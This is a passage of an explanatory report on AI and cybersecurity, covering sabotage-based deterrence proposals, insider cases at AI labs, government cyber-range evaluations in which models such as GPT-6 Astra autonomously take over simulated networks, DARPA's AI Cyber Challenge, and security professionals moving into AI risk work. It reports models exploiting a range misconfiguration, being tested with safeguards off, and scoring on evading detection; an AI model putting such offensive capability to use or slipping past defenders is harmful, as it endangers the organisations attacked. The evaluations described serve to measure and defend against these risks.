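Schmidt returned to the subject in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They compared AI to nuclear weapons and proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks, then, if necessary, by attacking data centres. They also called for keeping weights and advanced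 chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas this scheme relies on attacking before a rival succeeds. Governments would have to judge how close the rival is, and a mistake could start the conflict they hoped to avoid. The strategy is also hard to reconcile with SL5. If every state made its AI facilities almost impossible to penetrate, rivals would find it harder to see what was happening inside or to interfere without using force.

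### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the court complaint, the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television (Associated Press, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, The Times of Israel, 2026). The company found it on September 30 and added a camera to the room, which allegedly filmed the engineer looking behind the television. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, or trying to. No court has yet tested the allegations.

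The attorney general called the alleged theft attempt a serious threat to national security. But Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* noted that it was unclear whether the engineer had acted alone, for another company or for a state. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, though it was built on a $14 circuit board. The company also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

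If the allegations are true, the case is stronger evidence for worrying about insiders than for focusing on model weights. An isolated enclave would not have protected a conversation in a meeting room, but a specialist team did find the device while checking the room for surveillance equipment, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026).

An earlier case also involved an employee and information other than weights. In March 2024, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 files about the company's AI infrastructure while secretly working for Chinese companies. He allegedly pasted the material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs to evade Google's monitoring, according to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*. Two prosecutions are weak evidence of how often states try to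 steal weights, because more skilful thefts are less likely to end in court.

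## Measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks

The danger from a stolen model depends on what it can do, and governments worry particularly about models that can break into computers. In 2018, the evidence that AI would become good at this consisted of a few experiments and many informed predictions. By 2026, testers could leave a model alone on a simulated company network for a day and see whether it took control of it.

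This kind of evidence suits security professionals, who are used to proving that a weakness is real by exploiting it. They could not check Yudkowsky's dialogues about AGI or the stories in the Malicious Use report this way.

### From quizzes to real software

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions, such as which port encrypted web traffic normally uses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began its tests in 2023 by questioning models in chat, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Answers are quick to mark, but a model that can describe a technique may not be able to use it.

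Capture-the-flag puzzles test practical skill. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to read it. AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

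These puzzles mostly test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. A cyber range, a simulated network, tests whether a model can plan, remember what it has learned and recover from mistakes. Ranges take months to build and need far more computing power to run than puzzles do. Most have had no defenders, so a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a well-run company.

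Testers can also have a model look for unknown flaws in real software. Nobody planted these flaws, and they can't have appeared in the model's training data. But testers have no complete list of the flaws, so they can't tell how many the model missed, and people have to check each one it reports. Finding a flaw is also only part of attacking a company that uses the software.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, which the American security company SpecterOps helped design and build. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups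 the steps into nine milestones so testers can give credit for partial progress.

The table includes two other AISI ranges. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is a harder corporate network that AISI finished later in 2026.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
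| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 in a later report |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Completion rates leave out partial progress. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but averaged 16 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. Completion rates also depend on how many tokens a model can use. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more might do better than AISI's figures suggest.

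It helps to know where a model failed. In its first result on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial part, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack a power station or a factory.

### How fast the models are improving

To compare models over time, AISI estimates how long each of its narrow tasks would take a human expert. It then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes.

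In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

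The human times are uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the comparison fair, but this limit causes the results to understate what the models can do.

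Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore good, but the exact rate could easily be wrong, and a trend on self-contained tasks may not carry over to defended networks.

### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

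When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a "leap" in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It gave selected organisations early access so they could fix their software first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence for each skill separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

The claim about exploits held up well. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well, but some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and in others both models scored close to the maximum.

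It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in free usage to help organisations search, and earlier models might have found many of these flaws with the same funding.

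Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. In curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools the project had used before. Those tools included several AI scanners, so his experience is evidence against a sudden improvement more than against AI's ability to find flaws.

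Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, raised another objection in his testimony to the US Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). He argued that the new models were impressive but on trend. Early in 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would reach 87% a year later. Leading models scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. These scores are compatible with Epoch AI's finding, because a model can be on trend in general programming and ahead of trend in building exploits.

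None of these is a complete check on Anthropic. Mozilla was one of its partners, and other favourable reports came from partners that sell security services. AISI's tests were more independent, but they measured attacks on simulated networks and didn't check whether Anthropic had correctly counted flaws in real software.

Still, the results describe AI in terms that practitioners use for their own work. The security company Palo Alto Networks, for example, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. The defence contractor Booz Allen published its own ranking of models as attackers in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026).

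Public statements like these do not show how many practitioners changed their minds, and some came from companies with services to sell. They are also about hacking, and someone may accept that a model can break into a network without accepting that people could lose control of AI.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In September it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical. This was the first OpenAI model to reach a level at which the company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

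A model can reach the critical level in two ways, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*. It can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a whole attack on a difficult target when given only a general goal.

Irregular, an outside testing firm, agreed that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the new model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to fit poorly with the Critical rating, although OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened".

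GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component. A model may have read about these flaws in training. It scored 39% on a benchmark without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondhand account. If that figure is right, the perfect score overstated the model's ability on unfamiliar software, though exploiting more than a third of new flaws would still be considerable.

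### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy that further supported OpenAI's rating. AISI spent five months building the range, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers did not lay out a route for the attacker, and they added stronger protections, including software that automatically detects and blocks suspicious activity. AISI told the models to take control of the research network and gave them no hints.

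AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run that finished. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Progress in 2026 had exceeded AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them. That is hard to reconcile with Meserole's argument, six months earlier, that nobody should have been surprised.

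Headlines featured the fastest run, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians were higher, at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Even $429 is much less than a team of human specialists would cost.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. An error in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no staff using it, and nobody was watching for intruders.

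AISI had switched off the models' safeguards as well. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals may matter for only a limited time, because the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on security, expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

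Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks, which weakens the objection that it was artificial.

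### Adding defenders

The lack of defenders is a more serious objection, which AISI raised about its own work in April. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how much this matters by adding AI agents to defend the network. Attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time on undefended ranges, and between 0% and 55% on defended ones. In a military scenario, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company scenario, the attacker got in but took three times as long and captured 45% fewer machines.

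Models also seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on another set of simulated networks, found that the models left warning signs when they faced defences and that their results varied greatly between runs. Both papers predate GPT-6 Astra, but Irregular later tested it and found little improvement on evasion. Astra scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had improved on other kinds of task.

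This is good news for organisations with a security team that watches the network and responds quickly. It doesn't help those without one, and the automatic protection in Zero Energy did not stop either Astra model. No public test has yet shown how Astra would perform against a skilled human team. AISI has said its future ranges will include active monitoring and real-time response.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

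The 2018 report had left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. In 2025 the security researcher Tom Johansmeyer argued in *AI and Cyber*, a commentary for the British defence think-tank RUSI, that people feared AI attacks more than the evidence justified. He compared this fear with the idea of "cyber war", which RAND analysts had announced in 1993 and which, in his view, had never arrived in the form they described. He noted that warnings about AI often relied on words such as "could" and "may". He also quoted a US Army cyber official who thought AI was shifting the advantage towards defenders.

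Some of this is now out of date. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed later in 2025 was a documented attack, and the range results are measurements, though in artificial conditions. But his wider point about real-world harm still had some support in November 2026. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that officials had seen a surge in vulnerabilities being found and fixed, but no matching rise in attacks that used them. The maintainers of the Linux operating system, which runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

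Most attackers do not need new flaws. In the NCSC's annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with one of four familiar methods, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. A model that does original security research may therefore make less difference to most victims than one that cheaply searches the internet for neglected systems.

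Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, nevertheless warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. A flaw stays dangerous on every computer whose owner has not installed the fix, and the NCSC now tells organisations to install fixes within hours. Meserole expects the greatest effect on poorly funded targets such as water companies and local governments. The 2018 report had predicted that cheaper attacks would reach this kind of victim.

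By early December attackers had used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The British attack left some online benefit services unavailable for days. The government had not named the culprit. The news reports did not explain what the AI had done, so it is unclear whether the attackers needed it.

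Much of the dispute may depend on timing, because defenders who get a new model first can look for flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Through most of 2025, AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months. By December 2026 the NCSC, citing AISI's work, put the lag at four to six months, according to Help Net Security. A large software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital whose old equipment cannot take updates gains little from the delay. The NCSC advises replacing such systems or disconnecting them from the internet.

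## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

An early start helps defenders only if they can find and fix flaws quickly. From 2023 to 2025, the US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a public contest to build software that would do this without human help. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes and wanted the contest to bring AI and security specialists together. The contest is therefore a useful test of whether money, free AI models and publicity can draw security specialists towards AI.

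### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

DARPA had run a similar contest before language models were good enough to help. In August 2016, seven automatic systems, which DARPA called cyber reasoning systems, competed in Las Vegas for more than eight hours. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, patch its own copies and exploit the flaws in its opponents' copies.

The winner, Mayhem, earned its developer, ForAllSecure, $2 million and an invitation to play against human experts that weekend at DEF CON, one of the world's largest hacking conferences. Mike Walker, who managed the contest, said it would be shocking if Mayhem finished anywhere but last (DARPA, 2016).

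The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software instead of the simplified programs written for the 2016 contest. It rewarded only defence, so the teams no longer attacked one another.

### Prizes, free models and a city under siege

DARPA (2023) announced the contest at the Black Hat security conference and called on computer scientists, AI experts and software developers to join. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) put the initial prize fund at $18.5 million. Four months later, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) gave the larger total. Seven small businesses would receive $1 million each to take part, seven semifinal winners would receive $2 million each, and the top three finalists would share $8.5 million.

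The small-business money mattered because it came first, in March 2024. Judges awarded it based on written proposals, so a small company could pay staff before it had a working system. Four of the seven recipients listed by DARPA (2024) reached the final: Shellphish, Trail of Bits, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug. Anyone else could enter without funding.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied models, computing credits and advice. Before the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in model credits for development. In the scored round, a team could spend up to another $50,000 on models and $85,000 on cloud computing.

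DARPA held the semifinal at DEF CON in August 2024 and built a mock city there called Northbridge. In the story, a hacker known as "rat" was attacking the city, according to Trail of Bits (2024), a New York security company that competed. The exhibit drew more than 12,500 visits. The final's scored round began in late June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, during which nobody could touch the systems. DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on 8 August.

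### From source code to patch

One of the projects in the final was shadowsocks-libev, a program for relaying internet traffic. It had five flaws in the code that reads settings and other structured text. Each flaw let the program run past the end of a block of memory, which can crash it or give an attacker a way in. A cyber reasoning system would deal with such a flaw roughly as follows:

1. It takes in the source code and compiles it with a harness, a small program that passes inputs to one part of the software. It also adds a sanitizer, which stops the program and reports an error when it misuses memory.
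2. It searches for inputs or lines of code that look dangerous.
3. It proves the flaw by producing an input that makes the program crash or hang. It then runs the input again to check the result.
4. It works out the cause and writes a patch, such as a check on the length of the text.
5. It compiles the patched program, tries the harmful input again and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, it goes back to the fourth step with the error message.

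Some tasks covered a whole codebase and gave the system 12 hours. Others covered only a recent change and gave it six hours. For these, the system had to show that the input it used to crash the new version did not also crash the older one.

Fuzzing is the traditional way to do the search. A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, alters them at random and records which parts of the code run. When an altered input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. This can test a vast number of inputs, but it works badly when the program accepts only a strict format. If a program reads only compressed files, for example, almost any random change makes the file unreadable, and the program rejects it at the first check. A language model can read the source code, identify the required format and write a short script that produces a suitable file.

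The most detailed study of the contest measured how much this helped. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran ordinary fuzzing on its own against the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in the final. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in software written in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to have more complicated formats. Six of the seven finalists' systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, and the study attributes this largely to language models. (Ten of its 21 authors, including the lead author, belonged to the winning team. The rest came from the organisers and two other teams.)

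The models were particularly good at examining recent code changes, since they could read the altered lines and work out how to reach them. They did worse when an input had to pass through several steps of encryption, because small errors accumulated, and neither approach worked in those cases.

Language models wrote the patches, while older tools did most of the checking, which had limits. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code and had experts read the 53 patches that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 20. One rejected patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Others stopped an endless loop after an arbitrary number of repetitions without fixing its cause.

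### How the finalists divided the work

Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) noted shortly before the results that the finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace older tools or supplement them.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, combined many techniques in its system, Atlantis. The system ran several fuzzers and model-based searchers in parallel and let them share promising inputs. It had eight patch-writing agents and stopped as soon as one produced a valid patch. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team kept the parts separate so that one failure would not stop the rest.

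Trail of Bits broke the job into small, well-defined tasks and used models only where traditional tools fell short. It thought cheaper models would be good enough for such small tasks. Theori, which has staff in the United States and South Korea, gave models much more control. Its models listed suspected flaws, discarded the unlikely ones, then tried to prove and patch the rest.

Team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and program analysis, and spent only $1,100 on models during the final. It proved 41 flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta, which spent $29,400. The result suggests that older tools could still do much of the searching in 2025. They could not replace models for writing patches, and the team lost most of the points it might have earned for patches because of a bug in its submission software.

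### The scoring

The organisers tried to make points reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A working patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on a warning from a code-checking tool, which might be a false alarm | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the evidence about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Proofs, patches and verdicts earned full points if submitted immediately and half if submitted at the deadline. The organisers added up a team's points for each challenge and multiplied the total by a factor based on the team's accuracy. This allowed for some guessing but penalised teams that submitted whatever their models produced. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. At 50% accuracy it lost 6% of its points, and at 40% it lost 13%.

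In the semifinal, a team had to prove that a flaw existed before it could earn points for patching it. The organisers dropped this rule for the final because it penalised systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. Instead, they tested each patch against the harmful inputs found by all the teams, and people reviewed the patches afterwards.

### Results

About 40 teams entered the semifinal. Together they found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one real flaw in SQLite3, a widely used database program.

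DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43 of the 63, or 68%, compared with 25% in the semifinal. These are combined figures, and no single system did as well. The improvement is also hard to interpret because the teams had larger budgets, newer models, different software and different rules in the final.

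| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Patches counted (share correct) | Spent on models | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 37 (84%) | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 24 (79%) | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 63 (32%) | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 60 (23%) | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 (100%) | $2,900 | $57,800 |
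| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 4 (75%) | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 3 (33%) | $600 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Theori would have come second and won another $1.5 million without its penalty for inaccurate submissions.

Reliability decided much of the ranking. One challenge used Wireshark, a large program for examining network traffic, and its compiled files took about a terabyte of space. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive until around then but soon stopped scoring, probably because their systems ran out of space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied standard techniques reliably could have finished in the top three. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which method of finding flaws was best.

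The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11. CyberScoop reported that all 11 patches were for Java software. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12. Every finalist found at least one. These discoveries are better evidence of practical value than the discovery of planted flaws, because the organisers had based many of the planted flaws on known examples.

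DARPA said that patches took an average of 45 minutes and that each task cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* describes the $152 as the cost of each successful submission and puts total spending at $359,000, which implies more than 2,300 successes. But the counts in Zhang and colleagues' study add up to only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed, or roughly $800 each. DARPA may have included repeated proofs of the same flaw, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 for one flaw. Even $800 would be cheap for a good patch, although neither figure includes the salaries of the people who spent two years building the systems.

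### What happened to the systems

To accept their prizes, the finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the results, and the others did so later. DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million for teams that used their technology in software for critical infrastructure.

A published system can still be hard to use. The finalists ran theirs on large cloud clusters at a cost of hundreds of dollars per challenge, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers who need something that works on one computer. Zhang and colleagues list other obstacles, including access to language models and the lack of a standard way to connect the systems to a project's existing tools. A Georgia Tech project called OSS-CRS is trying to provide that standard. When DARPA announced the results, it invited maintainers to get in touch but gave no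 adoption figures.

General-purpose models have since become much better at finding flaws, so some of the finalists' complex tooling is less necessary. They have also made repair the bottleneck. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but that rose to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, of which 97 had patches, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

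The contest's scoring seems sensible because it gave more points for patches than for proofs of vulnerabilities and rewarded teams for presenting the evidence together. Companies have begun to do something similar outside the contest. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

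### Who the contest recruited

Many of the contestants had been automating security research for years. Shellphish had come third in the 2016 contest, and GrammaTech, which won small-business money in 2024, had helped build the system that came second. Members of Lacrosse had published research on automatic defence and repair since 2013. Taesoo Kim, the Georgia Tech professor who led Team Atlanta, described his group as a mix of engineers, programmers and security researchers like himself, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*.

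Language models were the new element for people like these. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest by the end, said members of the community had gone from "AI skeptics to advocates and adopters". He had an interest in saying so and cited no survey, but all seven finalists used language models to write patches, which gives his claim some support. DARPA had encouraged this by giving them free credits and weighting patches heavily in the scoring. Some of them would probably have adopted the models anyway, as many other programmers did in those years.

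There is less evidence that the contest brought in newcomers to security. Theori's team included AI researchers, but neither DARPA nor the teams' papers give the number of contestants from outside the field. The exhibit's 12,500 visits in 2024 came from people who had already chosen to attend a hacking conference.

The link to AI risk is weaker still. The contest treated AI as a tool for protecting ordinary software. Contestants did not have to defend a model's safeguards, stop a thief from copying its weights, or test whether it would pursue goals its makers had not intended. AI misuse came up mainly in arguments for holding the contest, as when DARPA's director warned that adversaries were using AI to strengthen their attacks. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that others could adapt the systems to write exploits, but respond that the same systems repair flaws.

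The contestants' known later work also mostly concerns tools. The three winning teams told CyberScoop they would put most of their prize money into further research or look for ways to sell their systems. Kim and two other members of Team Atlanta now list Microsoft as an affiliation. In June 2026, Trail of Bits assigned its whole security research organisation to an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*.

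Some contestants may have moved into AI risk work, perhaps through people they met at the AI companies, but DARPA's final results do not cover participants' later careers. The contest is fairly good evidence that prizes and free models can get security researchers to build with AI, but learning to use a model is a much smaller step than deciding to work on its possible dangers.

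## How security and intelligence professionals moved into AI risk work

Some people from cybersecurity and intelligence came to work on the dangers of AI by joining company boards or security teams, while others went to think-tanks or specialist firms. Moves by senior officials are the easiest to trace because organisations announce them. Engineers may change jobs without publicly explaining why, so the best-known careers may not be typical.

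### Boards and advisory councils

Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after retiring as head of both the NSA and US Cyber Command. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). The company said it had to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customers' data. It also expected him to help it learn how AI could defend institutions such as hospitals and schools from cyberattacks.

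These reasons fit the security framing closely. The Associated Press (2024) reported that OpenAI wanted protection from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors". Nakasone's statement was less specific. He said that OpenAI's mission matched his values and experience in public service, and that he looked forward to helping make AGI safe and beneficial. He did not mention spies or hackers, and nothing in the statement suggests that talk of adversaries drew him to OpenAI, though a press release is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

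OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation. Fortune (2024) noted that Nakasone was one of several new directors who joined after the company fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The company's new safety group replaced a team that OpenAI had disbanded after several of its leaders quit. OpenAI may have hoped that appointing a general would reassure people, but Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA secrets in 2013, publicly attacked the appointment.

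Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025. Its first 11 members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA director of cybersecurity with 38 years in the civil service. Two others had run the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Another member, Richard Fontaine, heads the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that employed two people who co-wrote the 2018 Malicious Use report. He also sits on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

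According to Anthropic (2025), the council would help it find uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, strengthen its partnerships with government, and support standards for responsible use. Of these aims, only the standards clearly concern risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way to secure a place in a lucrative market. The company's announcement partly supports this view, since it also advertises a $200 million partnership with the Defense Department and special models for national security customers. Members may still make the company more careful, but a seat on the council is weak evidence that someone has taken up AI risk work.

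### Think-tanks

Jason Matheny moved in the opposite direction, from worrying about catastrophes to working in intelligence. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'*, some of his colleagues had spent decades helping to eradicate smallpox, and he came to think that someone would eventually be able to rebuild the virus in a basement. While reading about the risks of biotechnology, he kept seeing the name of Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Matheny emailed him, unsure whether he had the right address. Marshall invited him to meet in Washington, which was Matheny's introduction to national security.

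A few years later, Matheny joined IARPA, which develops technology for US intelligence agencies, and later became its director. He was then the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He led White House policy on technology and national security before taking over RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a document submitted to Congress. He also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to CNAS's *Dr. Jason Matheny*. He was still RAND's chief executive in January 2026 (RAND, 2026), so he was in charge when it published the report on securing model weights.

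Jim Mitre's career was more conventional. He directed RAND's international security and defence policy programme and headed its global and emerging risks division. RAND appointed him chief research officer in January 2026.

Matheny's career suggests that this movement involved more than security experts discovering AI risk. He was already worried about extreme risks when he entered the intelligence world years earlier, and he later led institutes where people from both backgrounds could work. 80,000 Hours includes CSET and RAND's centre on AI and security among the employers it recommends to security professionals.

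### Company teams and specialist firms

Hands-on jobs at AI companies include protecting networks and model weights, and attacking the company's own models to test their safeguards. The careers of people in these jobs are harder to trace than those of board members. The security chiefs and the former NSA official who contributed to the SL5 draft show that people from both professions work on the same plans, but the list of contributors does not show what led them to this work.

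Some former officials do other work for AI companies. Joel Meyer was a director on the White House National Security Council and later held a senior post at the Department of Homeland Security, where he implemented the department's first AI task force. He now leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies, according to CSET's *Advisory Board*. His experience is useful to a company that wants government customers, whether or not his job involves much work on preventing harm.

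Specialist firms offer another route. One is Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills. 80,000 Hours lists it among the most established employers in AI security, alongside the frontier companies and government institutes.

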